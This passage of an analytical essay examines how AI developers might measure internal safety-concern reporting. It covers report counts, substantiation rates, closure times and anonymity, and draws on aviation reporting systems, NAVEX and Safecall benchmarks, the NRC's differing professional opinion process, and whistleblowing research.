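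On these terms, a large number of reports is welcome because each one may reveal a hazard before it kills someone. Analysts read the reports and send alerts to whoever can fix the problem. In 2023, for instance, the FAA confirmed after an alert that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern, and it arranged a correction. ASRS has issued more than 8,150 alerts from over 2.3 million reports, or about one for every 280. Other reports go into a public database that researchers and airlines can search for patterns.

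The number of reports still doesn't measure how safe flying is. The FAA points out that most reports are unverified and that they represent only a portion of similar events. It advises against using them to determine trends, though it thinks they may be very effective for identifying hazards. In 2020, reports fell by 39 percent, from 107,879 to 65,656, most likely because the pandemic had grounded much of the fleet, not because pilots had become afraid to report or flying had become safer. The number of reports at an AI developer could similarly rise and fall with the number of models it tests and launches.

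The threat of punishment can also change the number of reports. In August 2001, a new Danish law required aviation staff to report safety occurrences, made it illegal for the authorities to disclose the reports, and barred prosecutions based on them. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) found that flight safety reports then increased by more than 75 percent. Reporting became compulsory at the same time, so the increase can't all be attributed to the protection.

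In the Netherlands, by contrast, controllers' incident reports halved after the authorities prosecuted three air traffic controllers in 2000 over a 1998 runway incident at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, according to Flight International. The head of the Dutch air traffic service later told a workshop that Moxon covered, "We are still suffering because of it." Some other change may have contributed, but it is unlikely that the number of incidents had also halved.

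AI developers can copy only part of this arrangement. A company that runs its own channel is in the same position as the FAA in 1975, because it receives the reports and also decides who gets promoted or dismissed. An outside hotline operator helps with anonymity, but the company still judges the case. Immunity is also less useful to an AI engineer than to a pilot. Pilots often report their own mistakes and want immunity for them, whereas the engineer who thinks a colleague's two-day test was too weak has done nothing wrong and fears the reaction of the people whose launch she might delay.

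### Two reports a year

ASRS collects reports from a whole industry, while a single developer has very few to work with. At NAVEX's median rate, a developer with 4,000 employees would receive 66 reports a year. If 3 percent of them concerned model safety, it would receive about two safety reports a year. The 3 percent is a guess and may be too high, since it is more than four times the share of reports in NAVEX's data that concern product quality and safety.

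Counts this small vary a great deal by luck. The standard way to describe the variation is the Poisson distribution, which applies when events happen independently at a steady average rate. If the long-run average is λ reports a year, the probability of getting exactly k in a given year is

P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

A developer knows k, the number of reports it received, and wants to estimate λ, the true average per year. After a year with two reports, the 95 percent interval for λ runs from about 0.24 to 7.2. If λ were 0.24, the chance of getting two or more reports in a year would be only 2.5 percent. If λ were 7.2, the chance of getting two or fewer would also be 2.5 percent. So the developer can't tell whether its staff raise a safety concern about once every four years or about once every seven weeks.

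A year with no reports is just as hard to interpret. With k = 0 the formula reduces to e^(−λ), which is about 5 percent when λ is 3, so by the usual statistical standard zero reports are compatible with an average of up to three a year. Shorter periods are even harder to interpret. If the average were two a year, directors who receive quarterly updates, as at Anthropic, would see no safety reports in about 61 percent of quarters (e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61), so an empty update gives them little reason for reassurance or alarm.

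Trends are no easier to spot. Suppose the developer receives two safety reports one year and five the next. If nothing had changed, and each of the seven was equally likely to arrive in either year, the second year would still get five or more of them 23 percent of the time. With ten reports, the second year would get eight or more about one time in 18. Combining years narrows the interval, and ten reports over five years would put it between 1.0 and 3.7 a year. But over five years an AI developer may replace its models, its safety rules and many of its staff, so the average may not describe the company as it is now.

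These intervals probably understate the uncertainty, because reports don't arrive independently. One disputed launch might lead six engineers to report the same weak test, after which nobody reports anything for a year. ASRS deals with this by combining reports about the same event into one database record. A developer's figure is hard to interpret unless readers know whether it counts those six reports as six or as one.

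The total number of reports on all subjects is steadier. A count of 66 is compatible with averages from about 51 to 84, so a company could notice if the total doubled. But on these assumptions, 64 of the 66 reports are not about model safety.

### What goes into the count

The expected number of reports also depends on which messages the company logs. In NAVEX's data, organisations that track every source, including emails and conversations with managers, had a median of 2.36 reports per 100 employees. Those that track only the web form and the hotline had a median of 1.06. Logging may not explain the whole gap, because organisations that track every source may also be better at encouraging people to speak. Still, a developer that stopped logging informal messages could see its rate drop sharply without any change in what its staff did.

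Here is what the same developer, with 4,000 employees and 3 percent of reports about model safety, would expect under several of the published medians:

| Median used | Reports per 100 employees | All reports in a year | Safety reports in a year | Chance of a year with no safety reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAVEX, all sources tracked | 2.36 | 94 | 2.8 | 6% |
| NAVEX, all organisations | 1.65 | 66 | 2.0 | 14% |
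| NAVEX, web and hotline only | 1.06 | 42 | 1.3 | 28% |
| NAVEX, Europe | 0.77 | 31 | 0.9 | 40% |
| ASIC | 0.22 | 9 | 0.3 | 77% |

With nine reports, the developer in the last row would miss NAVEX's cut-off and disappear from the benchmark.

ASIC compared its median of 0.22 with a NAVEX median of 2.21 for 2024, a tenfold difference, but warned that the two were not directly comparable. The 2.21 covers organisations that track reports from all sources. NAVEX's median that year was 1.57 for all its organisations and 1.04 for those that track only web and hotline reports. The 1.04 is probably the closest match, because ASIC had asked about designated whistleblower channels, and using it reduces the difference to a factor of about five. NAVEX also excludes organisations with few reports, which must account for some of the remaining difference.

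Companies also disagree about what qualifies as a report. About 8 percent of the contacts in NAVEX's data are questions, not allegations. In the Australian study, companies judged that, on average, 39 percent of disclosures fell within the scope of their whistleblower programmes. About 10 percent of the reports in NAVEX's data come from third parties such as suppliers and customers, who are not counted as employees. A developer that hires many outside testers could therefore raise its number of reports per employee just by inviting them to use the hotline.

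Merging channels can have a larger effect than any of these. Suppose the developer also has a forum for safety suggestions, as Anthropic does, and staff post 60 concerns there in a year. If the developer adds the forum to its case system, its safety reports rise from 2 to 62 and its overall rate from 1.65 to 3.15, though staff are no more willing to speak up. Splitting channels lowers the rate for each one. If the developer opens a separate hotline for model safety and leaves the other 64 reports with HR, the hotline will have a rate of 0.05 per 100 employees. It would look almost unused next to the NAVEX median, even though it receives every safety report that the old channel did.

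## What does the share of substantiated reports show?

A developer that had counted its reports would next want to know how many of them were true. The usual answer is the substantiation rate, which NAVEX calculates as follows:

substantiation rate = (substantiated + partly substantiated) ÷ (substantiated + partly substantiated + unsubstantiated)

An allegation is substantiated if investigators find it correct as reported, partly substantiated if they find some of it correct, and unsubstantiated if they find it inaccurate. The calculation excludes questions, open cases and cases that investigators closed for lack of information.

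These rules affect the rate. Suppose an engineer reports that her team skipped a test, that her manager told them to, and that someone forged the results. If investigators confirm only the skipped test, the case counts as much as one in which they confirm all three claims. The label "insufficient information" matters even more. A company that closes 100 allegations, 32 as substantiated and 68 as unsubstantiated, has a rate of 32 percent. If its investigators had marked 28 of the 68 as "insufficient information" instead, the rate would be 32 out of 72, or 44 percent, even though they had confirmed no more allegations.

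As it happens, 44 percent was also the median rate among NAVEX's customers in 2025. It was 41 percent in 2022 and reached a record 46 percent in 2024. The middle half of organisations ranged from 28 to 62 percent. Rates vary even more between kinds of report:

| Kind of report | Substantiated, 2024 | Substantiated, 2025 | Median days to close, 2024 | Median days to close, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
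| Imminent threat to people, animals or property | 90% | 83% | 9 | 16 |
| Product quality and safety | 59% | 69% | 20 | 36 |
| Health and safety | 70% | 64% | 16 | 23 |
| Accounting and auditing | 61% | 46% | 38 | 40 |
| Bribery and corruption | 39% | 40% | 92 | 68 |
| Discrimination | 33% | 32% | 27 | 32 |
| Retaliation | 18% | 16% | 32 | 35 |
| All reports (median organisation) | 46% | 44% | 21 | 28 |

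The rates for each kind of report combine cases from all organisations, so large companies affect these rates more than they affect the bottom row.

The share of substantiated reports depends partly on how easy the claims are to check. An investigator can often see an imminent threat, but retaliation depends on a manager's motive, which is hard to prove. The difference in their substantiation rates probably doesn't mean that people invent retaliation five times as often as imminent threats. The share also depends on which reports get logged. Organisations substantiated a median of 60 percent of the reports that arrived outside the hotline and web form, mostly in person, compared with 33 percent of hotline reports. Managers may be more likely to log a conversation when they already believe what they heard.

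### What closure time leaves out

The median closure time rose by a third in 2025, from 21 to 28 days. NAVEX suggests that heavier workloads and more complex cases may be responsible, and perhaps AI tools whose output staff have to check. But the slowest organisations got faster, with the 90th percentile falling from 120 days to 88. The typical organisation's average closure time, rather than its median, was 42 days in both years.

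Some of the increase may come from a change in how organisations record closures. Same-day closures jumped in 2024 and fell back in 2025. NAVEX warns that another department is often still investigating these cases after the compliance team has marked them closed. If organisations closed fewer cases this early in 2025, their recorded closure times became longer but more accurate.

A company can also close a case without fixing the problem. In 2025, organisations took no action on 13.7 percent of the reports they substantiated, and organisations with fewer than 2,500 employees took none on 35.9 percent. About a third of substantiated reports led to discipline and only 7.1 percent to a change of policy. If a manager skipped a biological-weapons test and someone reported it, the company could substantiate the report, discipline the manager and close the case within a month without testing the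 model.

### Good reports or good investigations

NAVEX reads a high substantiation rate as a sign that employees make good reports and that investigators do good work. The difficulty is that one number can't tell them apart. Let p be the share of reports that are well founded, s the share of those that investigators confirm, and f the share of the other reports that they wrongly confirm. The substantiation rate S is then

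S = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Suppose a company receives 100 reports, of which 50 are well founded. Its investigators confirm 30 of the well-founded reports (60 percent) and wrongly confirm two of the other 50 (4 percent), so the company substantiates 32 reports. A second company also receives 100 reports, but only 32 are well founded, and its investigators make no mistakes. Both companies substantiate 32 percent of their reports, but the first has marked 20 well-founded reports "unsubstantiated".

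A higher share of substantiated reports isn't necessarily better. The share can rise because investigators confirm reports too readily, or because frightened staff come forward only when they have documents to prove their case. A company that set its compliance team a target for the share would give the team a reason to discourage the uncertain, early reports that are most useful for preventing accidents.

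The remedy is to have independent reviewers re-examine a random sample of closed cases. The sample has to include cases marked "unsubstantiated" and "insufficient information", and the reviewers should reach their own conclusion before they learn the original one. They also need the power to collect new evidence. If the first investigator never asked for the test logs, a reviewer who reads only the case file will probably make the same mistake.

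At the first company, 20 of the 68 unsubstantiated reports were well founded, so a random sample of 20 of the 68 would contain about six. With estimates of s and f from such a review, the company could work backwards to the share of reports that were well founded:

p = (S − f) ÷ (s − f) = (0.32 − 0.04) ÷ (0.60 − 0.04) = 0.50

Small samples give rough estimates. If reviewers find six well-founded reports in a sample of 20 from a large set of files, the true share could be anywhere from about 12 to 54 percent. A developer with two safety reports a year can have someone re-examine both instead of sampling. Appeals are a poor substitute for re-examination because they cover only the cases that reporters were willing to keep pursuing.

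### Reports at second hand

Stubben and Welch found that the substantiation rate also depends on how the reporter learned of the problem. They studied more than two million reports that listed American companies received through NAVEX's systems between 2004 and 2017. Management was 47.7 percent more likely to substantiate a second-hand report than a first-hand one, according to their article in CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?* (2019). A later summary of the research in Harvard Business Review, *Leaders Find Hearsay More Credible Than Firsthand Reports* (2025), gives a larger difference, "nearly twice as likely".

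One explanation is that second-hand reports are better. People with first-hand knowledge may have taken part in the wrongdoing and be afraid to come forward, while few people bother to report a petty grievance on someone else's behalf. Welch adds in Security Magazine that people who report second-hand have usually done some checking first.

The subject of the reports may also matter. Radical Compliance's *Study* (2019) notes that second-hand reports are more likely to concern accounting or business integrity, which companies substantiate more often than complaints about workplace conduct. This probably isn't the whole explanation. In NAVEX's 2025 data, the median substantiation rate was 50 percent for accounting and 39 percent for workplace conduct. At those rates, even if every second-hand report had been about accounting and every first-hand report about workplace conduct, second-hand reports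 would be only 28 percent more likely to be substantiated.

A third possibility is that managers find second-hand reporters more believable. Stubben, Burris and colleagues, in *Not just hearsay and rumor*, added experiments to the data on company reports. According to Harvard Business Review's summary, managers claimed to trust first-hand accounts more but often treated second-hand ones as more credible, because they thought second-hand reporters wanted to help and had vetted the information. The managers may have been right, but if they were wrong, the 47.7 percent measures their trust in the reporters and not the accuracy of the reports. Reviewers could help settle the question by re-examining a sample of cases without knowing how the reporter had learned of the problem.

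A company would be unwise to turn away second-hand reports. The inspector general of the American intelligence agencies once used a form stating that the office needed first-hand information to find an urgent concern credible. At an AI developer, such a rule would exclude a report from an engineer who heard from testers on another team that they had skipped a test.

### When experts disagree

Re-examination works when there is a fact to find, such as whether the skipped test has results. But if the question is whether two days of testing were enough, a second reviewer only adds another opinion. OpenAI doesn't formally investigate such concerns. A company that included the concern about the weak test in its substantiation rate could call that concern unsubstantiated because the team followed the rules, or substantiated because another expert agreed with the engineer. Either choice is defensible,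 so the rate would mean very little.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, lets its staff dispute an established technical, legal or policy position by filing a "differing professional opinion" (DPO). A separate "non-concurrence" process covers decisions still in draft. The NRC's July 2023 directive sets out the steps for a DPO (NRC, 2023).

An employee is normally expected to discuss the disagreement with managers first. These conversations have no time limit, and nobody has to record them. If they don't resolve it, the employee fills in a form that describes the NRC's position, the likely consequences if the NRC doesn't change it, the opposing view, and some alternatives. The employee rates the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity as high, medium or low, and may suggest experts to review it. The programme doesn't accept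 anonymous submissions, but a manager can submit the form for someone who wants their name kept confidential.

The programme manager screens the form and may try to broker an agreement. If that fails, the NRC sets up a panel, normally three people, including one from the employee's list if there is one. The chair can't be the employee's direct or second-line supervisor, and as far as possible the panel excludes anyone who helped form the disputed position. The panel first agrees with the employee on a written summary of the issues, so that it reviews the concerns the employee raised. It then examines records, interviews people and writes a report, without considering the employee's qualifications or motives.

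A senior manager, usually the head of the office responsible for the disputed position, makes the decision. The manager doesn't have to follow the panel's advice but must explain the decision in enough detail for an independent reader to understand the reasons. NRC employees can appeal to the agency's executive director or, in some cases, to the commissioners. If the decision calls for changes, the manager assigns them, sets deadlines and keeps the employee updated. The NRC keeps the case file for 30 years and may publish it if the employee asks.

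The panel may still describe individual claims as substantiated or unsubstantiated. In NRC's *Columbia Generating Station White Finding DPO Panel Report* (2018), which concerns a nuclear plant in Washington State, the panel divided one disagreement into separate points. One was that an inspection report had failed to say who identified a problem. The panel read the report, concluded that the plant's operator had identified the problem, and marked the point "unsubstantiated". A developer could divide the weak-test concern in the same way. It could check whether testers spent two days on the test and whether they tried to get around the model's refusals, but it would still have to judge whether that was enough.

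### Use, speed and reputation

Few people use the DPO programme. The NRC (2014) counted 28 DPOs since 2004, of which 24 had led to a decision and one had been withdrawn. That is two to three DPOs a year, close to the two safety reports a year expected at a developer with 4,000 employees. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), NRC staff now use the DPO and non-concurrence processes a combined total of about ten times a year or fewer, while the agency makes thousands of decisions.

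The procedure has also been slow. The 2023 directive aimed for a decision within 135 business days, or 27 weeks, and the NRC didn't always meet that target. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a case in which an emergency diesel generator exploded at the Palo Verde nuclear plant. The plant's licence allowed the reactor to run for up to 10 days without the generator. The NRC agreed to extend this to 21 days and then to 62, and an NRC employee filed a DPO opposing the decision. Even a review that met the target of 135 business days would have ended long after the 62 days were over.

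In March 2026 the NRC cut its target time for DPOs to between 11 and 21 business days. The old schedule gave a DPO panel 75 business days just to write its report. A new screening tool now ranks each issue by safety significance, and reviewers set their other work aside. Mike King, the agency's executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that many of the issues "are not all that safety significant" and that the changes would not make reviews less thorough. It is too early to tell whether reviews will stay as thorough. The NRC had tried the new approach on only two cases, which took 7.5 business days on average, and both were non-concurrences, not DPOs.

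Survey results differ on how well the programme works. In 2014 the NRC surveyed the 12 people who had filed DPOs and still worked there. All nine who replied said that managers had heard their views, and seven said that the process had added value to the final decision. These are good results, but the survey left out anyone who had filed a DPO and then quit. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) reported on a survey of staff who had made formal objections, in which only 32 percent said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding. The two surveys may have covered different processes, so they don't necessarily contradict each other.

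Staff who have never used the programme have doubts about it too. The NRC's inspector general concluded in 2000 that staff did not consider it effective, and that offices ran it inconsistently and slowly. A study of reprisals, released in NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), reports that in a 2015 survey about 62 percent of employees were willing to use one of the two processes and about 15 percent were not. Of the unwilling employees, 82 percent gave fear of negative consequences as a reason.

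The NRC redacted the survey results of people who had filed DPOs, to protect their anonymity. Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, published an unredacted page with results from 2013 and 2016. In the 2016 survey, 100 percent of respondents said that they had suffered a negative consequence, but every result was either 0 or 100 percent, and Lochbaum acknowledges that there may have been only one respondent. A company with two safety reports a year would have the same trouble with a satisfaction survey.

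### Measures for a judgement

The NRC has struggled to measure the programme. Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, collected more than 400 concerns about the two processes. The NRC could confirm only those about delay, because its tracking systems held no data on the rest. NASA, the FAA and the Food and Drug Administration had similar programmes, and none measured performance except through survey questions.

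Harrison rejects the number of cases as a measure and offers a more useful idea, the "viable" differing view, meaning one that would substantially change a decision or its basis under the right conditions. Such a view does no good if the person who holds it stays silent or if the review reaches the wrong conclusion. Harrison also found wide agreement at the NRC that the agency would keep the programme even if the programme never changed a decision, because the agency values giving staff a formal way to be heard. That is a reasonable view of how to treat employees, but a channel that never changes anything doesn't make a reactor or an AI model safer.

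For the weak test, a developer can start with timing. Suppose the engineer raises her concern on Monday 1 June, the company decides on Friday 12 June to launch, and the concern reaches the executive responsible on Monday 15 June. That took two weeks, half of NAVEX's median closure time, but the concern still arrived too late to affect the decision. The useful figures are the share of concerns that reached someone before the decision who had the authority to delay the launch, and the number of days that person had to consider them.

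The company can then check whether the executive gave reasons. Someone outside the dispute could read a sample of decisions and judge whether each one answers the engineer's points. "We considered the issue and are comfortable" would fail, while "A longer test of a similar model last month found nothing, and the safeguards are the same" would pass, even if the engineer still disagrees. This measures the quality of the explanation, so a well-written decision can pass and still be wrong.

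A third measure is whether a test, a safeguard or a launch date changed in response to a concern. The company has to record its plan when the concern arrives, or it may later credit the concern with a change it was going to make anyway. The aim can't be a high rate of change, because some concerns are mistaken. But if a company received 30 serious concerns over several years and changed nothing in response, its directors should want to know why.

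Finally, the company can check whether later events confirmed the concern, though the absence of an accident is only weak evidence that the concern was wrong. If the engineer believes there is a 5 percent chance that the model will help someone cause serious harm within a year, she also believes there is a 95 percent chance that it won't. A year without serious harm is therefore almost as likely if she is right as if there was no danger. And if the company strengthened the safeguards because of her concern, that may be why no harm occurred.

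A better check is to run the test she asked for, even after the launch, by having testers spend another ten days trying to get around the model's refusals. If they succeed, this shows that the first test was too weak, ideally before anyone has been hurt. Failure would support the decision without proving it right. A company that did this for a random sample of the concerns it had rejected would learn how often its experts were wrong to dismiss their colleagues' concerns. This is the closest equivalent to re-examining closed misconduct cases, but it takes far more labor, since each case may need days of skilled work.

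| Measure | What the company has to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The right person saw the concern in time | When staff raised it, when it reached someone able to delay the launch, and when that person decided | The person may have received it without reading it |
| The decision gave reasons | A written answer to each point | Good reasons on paper can support a bad decision |
| A test, safeguard or launch changed | The plan before the concern and after it | The company may have been about to make the change anyway |
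| Later evidence supported the concern | Results of further tests, and incidents | A lack of incidents says little about a rare danger |

### Weighting by severity

All of these measures, like the substantiation rate, treat a confusing form and a missing biological-weapons test as equal unless the company weights them by severity. Let wᵢ be the weight of concern i, and let cᵢ be 1 if the company handled it properly and 0 if it didn't. The weighted share is

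Σ wᵢcᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ

Suppose a developer receives nine minor concerns, each with a weight of 1, and one about the biological-weapons test, with a weight of 20. It handles the nine minor ones well and ignores the other. The unweighted share of concerns handled well is 90 percent, but the weighted share is 9 out of 29, or 31 percent.

However, the weights are a matter of opinion, and they largely determine the result. If the serious concern had a weight of 5, the result would be 64 percent, and with a weight of 100 it would be 8 percent. Directors should also see the plain counts at each level of severity, so that the weights can't hide the one serious case.

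Someone other than the person responsible for the launch should set the severity rating before the outcome is known. The rating should describe how bad the outcome would be if the reporter were right. If it also reflects doubts about whether the reporter is right, an unpopular concern will get a low rating before anyone has examined it. The NRC asks employees for their own rating on its form, and a developer could keep that rating next to the official one. Where the two differ widely, an independent reviewer should recheck the official rating, because calling a concern minor is the easiest way to improve the weighted figure.

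## What does the use of anonymity show?

A case system also records whether each reporter gave a name. Many compliance teams treat the share of reports that are anonymous as a measure of fear, reasoning that people who feel safe give their names.

Suppose the engineer with the weak test wants to report it without giving her name. She opens a web form that an outside company runs, describes the problem, and receives a case number and a password. The company passes her report to the developer but not her identity, which it may not know. If the developer's investigator has a question, he posts it on the platform, where she can log in and answer. If she never logs in again, he cannot reach her.

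In *The design and evaluation of an anonymous, two-way, ethics management reporting system*, Young (2015) proposed a more secure reporting system that encrypts messages, disguises the reporter's internet connection and strips identifying data from attached files. In Young's experiments, people thought online systems protected anonymity significantly better than phone hotlines or a manager's open-door policy.

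### How many people withhold their names

At the median organisation in NAVEX's data, 55 percent of reports in 2025 were anonymous, and the middle half of organisations ranged from 30 to 72 percent. Safecall's *Whistleblowing Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers the outside hotline and web form that Safecall runs for about 1,200 organisations. It found that 56 percent of reports were anonymous, 25 percent were named, and 19 percent were "semi-anonymous", an option that gives reporters some protection while making it easier for the company to follow up.

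However, NAVEX's figures for each kind of report imply that only about 28 percent of all reports it collected were anonymous, probably because some busy organisations log many reports that staff make in person or by email. At the median organisation, 3 percent of such reports were anonymous, compared with 50 percent of hotline reports and 71 percent of web reports.

The share of anonymous reports also depends on their subject. Across all organisations, 43 percent of reports about rudeness and disrespect were anonymous, compared with 18 percent of those about product quality and safety and 7 percent of those about imminent threats. Someone reporting a colleague's behaviour has more reason to stay anonymous than someone reporting a faulty product. A developer whose safety reports were 20 percent anonymous would therefore look unusually trusted compared with the overall median, even though that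 share is ordinary for product-safety reports. Even someone who is frightened may have to give a name. Only 31 percent of retaliation reports were anonymous, perhaps because a company can't easily protect someone it can't identify.

The anonymous rate can also change because people switch reporting channels. At Safecall, it rose from 47 percent in 2019 to 56 percent in 2025, while the share of reports made through the web rose from 30 to 71 percent. In 2025, 63 percent of Safecall's web reports were anonymous, compared with 49 percent of its phone reports. Applying each channel's 2025 anonymous rate to the 2019 mix of channels gives an overall rate of about 46 percent, close to the actual 47. The move from phone to web can therefore account for the whole increase. Fear could still be part of the cause, since some people may have chosen the web because it felt more anonymous.

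### Fear or confidence

Corporate Compliance Insights' *Increased Anonymous Reporting is a Signal Compliance Leaders Cannot Ignore* sets out the pessimistic view of Gregory Keating, an employment lawyer, that job insecurity and fear of retaliation are leading more people to hide their names. This trend is hard to see in NAVEX's median anonymity rates, which were 56, 56, 54 and 55 percent in the four years to 2025. It is clearer at Ethico, another hotline provider, which recorded its largest one-year rise in anonymity in 2025 (Park, 2026, *The 2026 Hotline & Investigation Management Benchmark Report*).

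Safecall's *The state of speak‑up culture in 2026* (2026) takes the opposite view, that anonymity is often a practical safeguard that lets people speak up early rather than a sign of distrust. Safecall sells anonymous reporting, but the argument is reasonable. If the engineer would have kept quiet without the web form, her anonymous report is good news.

A falling rate of anonymous reporting is just as ambiguous. NAVEX's median rate fell from 65 percent in 2009 to 56 percent in 2017, and Security Magazine reported NAVEX's explanation that more employees trusted the system. NAVEX also thought more reports were arriving by routes where the company was likely to know the reporter's name. But the rate would also fall if the most frightened people stopped reporting altogether.

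Suppose a company receives 60 reports a year, of which 30 are anonymous. The next year could go in any of these ways:

| What changes | Named | Anonymous | Total | Anonymous rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A better tool attracts people who used to keep quiet | 30 | 60 | 90 | 67% |
| Ten people who would have given their names are now afraid to | 20 | 40 | 60 | 67% |
| Ten people who would have withheld their names now feel safe giving them | 40 | 20 | 60 | 33% |
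| Half of the people who would have reported anonymously now say nothing | 30 | 15 | 45 | 33% |

The total number of reports distinguishes the good news from the bad here, but only because the number of problems stays the same. At Safecall, reports rose from one for every 520 employees in 2020 to one for every 365 in 2025. That fits the first row better than the second, though an increase in misconduct could also have caused the rise.

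The return rate, the share of anonymous reports whose author logs in again at least once, is another clue. NAVEX's median was 31 percent in 2025, up from 26 percent in 2024 but below the peak of 36 percent in 2019. Reporters who come back to answer questions probably have some confidence in the tool, but those who don't may be afraid, may have lost the case number, or may not know that anyone replied. NAVEX also counts returns when the investigator hadn't asked anything, so a developer would learn more from the share of its questions that anonymous reporters answered.

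Staff can be asked about fear directly in a survey. The most useful question for people who reported anonymously is whether they would have reported if they had been required to give their name. A survey can also include people who did not report. If their fear is rising while the anonymous rate falls, the last row of the table becomes the most likely explanation.

Park advises compliance teams to set public targets for reducing anonymity. This seems unwise, because the easiest way to meet such a target is to press people for their names or make the anonymous form harder to find. The number of anonymous reports also depends on when the company records the caller's choice. At Ethico, 53 to 55 percent of people who began a hotline call anonymously had identified themselves by the end. For every 100 people who begin anonymously, a company would therefore count 100 anonymous reports if it recorded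 their choice at the start of the call, but about 46 if it recorded it at the end.

### Does an anonymous option bring in more reports?

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires listed companies to offer an anonymous channel, but Kaplan, Pany and colleagues noted in *An examination of anonymous and non-anonymous fraud reporting channels* that little was known about how well such channels worked compared with named ones. In their experiment, 65 business students read about an earlier whistleblowing case and said how likely they were to report a fraud. According to Scherbarth and Behringer's review, anonymity made the students more willing to report only if they thought the earlier case had ended badly. That makes sense, because people have less need to hide their identity at a company that treats reporters well.

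Other experiments in the review are less encouraging. Pope and Lee found that an anonymous channel did not change 97 business students' overall willingness to report. Kaplan and Schultz found that students were less inclined to go to management or the audit department when an anonymous channel was also available, so the channel may partly divert reports from those routes. Results are also mixed on who should run the channel, with two experiments favouring an outside provider and two favouring the company itself.

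Nearly all of these experiments asked students what they would do in an imaginary company, where they had no job to lose. *Influences on students decisions to report cheating* describes a laboratory experiment that measured actual reports of cheating. Anonymity made no significant difference in that experiment either, but reporting rates were high overall, and reporting a fellow student is less risky than reporting a boss.

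Data from real companies are more favourable to anonymous channels. In a study of 231 listed Australian companies, those with anonymous channels detected more fraud, but only among small firms. Companies that set up such a channel may also look harder for fraud in other ways, so the channel may not explain all of the difference.

The strongest evidence that protection matters comes from a field experiment in Bangladesh. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, surveyed 2,245 garment workers by phone about harassment by their supervisors. For some workers, the survey automatically recorded a random subset of answers as complaints, whatever the worker had said. A worker whose supervisor saw a "yes" could plausibly say the survey had recorded it automatically. Reports of sexual harassment rose by 271 percent and reports of physical harassment by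 290 percent. Without this protection, under 2 percent of workers reported each type.

The random answers don't ruin the statistics. If the survey turns a share g of all answers into "yes", and a share r of workers intend to say "yes", the recorded share is

y = g + (1 − g) × r, so r = (y − g) ÷ (1 − g)

With g at 20 percent and a recorded share of 28 percent, for example, 10 percent of workers intended to complain.

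Boudreau and colleagues also tried leaving out the names of the worker's team and supervisor, and this did not significantly increase reporting. Harassment in a garment factory is very different from a disputed safety test, but the contrast suggests that people want to be able to deny having complained, and that removing a few identifying details may not make that possible.

### How investigators treat reports without names

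In NAVEX's data, the median substantiation rate in 2025 was 50 percent for named reports and 34 percent for anonymous ones. The real gap is probably wider, because these rates exclude cases with insufficient information, which are probably more common among anonymous reports. But anonymity can't be the only influence on these rates, because web reports are more often anonymous than hotline reports, yet organisations substantiate a larger share of them (39 percent against 33 percent).

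Investigators may also believe anonymous reporters less. Guthrie, Norman and Rose gave allegations to 84 audit executives at American companies, who judged the anonymous ones significantly less credible. Young, Courtney and colleagues (2020) found the same bias among investigators who read a one-way report (*The impact of anonymous, two-way, computer-mediated communication on perceived whistleblower credibility*). When the investigators instead read a two-way exchange of messages, credibility did not differ significantly between anonymous and named reports, and they allocated similar amounts to investigating each.

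This is a good argument for two-way systems, but the exchanges were simulated, and the whistleblower always replied. At the median organisation in NAVEX's data, about 69 percent of anonymous reporters never follow up on their report. Blind re-examination of closed cases could check for this bias too.

### When only five people could know

Suppose the engineer's anonymous report includes details about the weak test that only the five people who have read the test logs could know. Even if the platform works perfectly, any reader who knows who those people are can narrow the reporter down to one of the five.

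If the manager knows nothing else, each of the five has a 20 percent chance of being the reporter. But if the engineer complained about the test in a meeting, the manager might think she is ten times as likely to have reported it as any one of the others, which raises her chance to 10 in 14, or 71 percent. In *Call on AI companies*, an appeal for developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, one insider expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". A strong suspicion is enough for the manager to give her duller work, and the manager may treat one of the other four badly by mistake.

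Her writing may also identify her, because style can reveal an author (*Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks*, 2023) and employers hold plenty of emails and memos for comparison. *Occluded Oculus* (2026) quotes research showing that people with a distinctive style and a narrow range of topics are especially easy to re-identify, and many specialists fit that description. It also cites a figure of about 10,000 words for a confident match. Most reports are far shorter, but five suspects are much easier to tell apart than five thousand. Deleting names and job titles doesn't solve the problem, because subtler clues in a text can still identify people, as Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) show in *A False Sense of Privacy*.

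She could ask an AI model to rewrite the report, as some of Safecall's clients think their employees already do. That might hide her writing style but not what she knows. If she used her employer's own model, the company might also have a log of the conversation.

She could instead be vague. Hundreds of people could have written "one of our biological tests was too weak", but an investigator can't do much with it. He might ask which model she means, and then how she knows how long the test took. Her first answer would narrow the possible reporters to 20 people, and her second to five. In a small team, an anonymous reporter may stop replying because answering useful questions could identify her, so a low return rate there doesn't necessarily mean that she distrusts the software.

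The company can make it less obvious that anyone has reported by reviewing four random tests for every one it reviews because of a report. A request for the logs then no longer shows that somebody complained, which gives the engineer the kind of deniability that the garment workers had. This works only if the investigator also hides the text of the report from the engineer's manager.

Publishing figures by team can undo this protection. If a developer announces that its five-person biological testing team made one anonymous report last quarter, the team's manager learns that one of five people complained. Leaving that team out of the table doesn't help if the published total is three and the other teams' figures add up to two. Park recommends analysing anonymity by organisational unit to find trouble spots, which is sensible for a warehouse with 800 workers but risky for a specialised safety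 team. A developer would do better to publish one combined figure for its safety teams, covering several years. AIWI's survey of AI company insiders goes further by not requiring them to name their employer.

A low anonymous rate in such a team is also weak evidence of trust. People may sign their reports because they expect the manager to guess who wrote them anyway, and signing makes it harder for the company to deny later that it knew who had complained. Others may see that anonymity is impossible and not report at all. The rate can also be low by chance. If each reporter has a 55 percent chance of withholding their name, a team that makes two reports will sign both about one time in five.

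## How can retaliation be measured?

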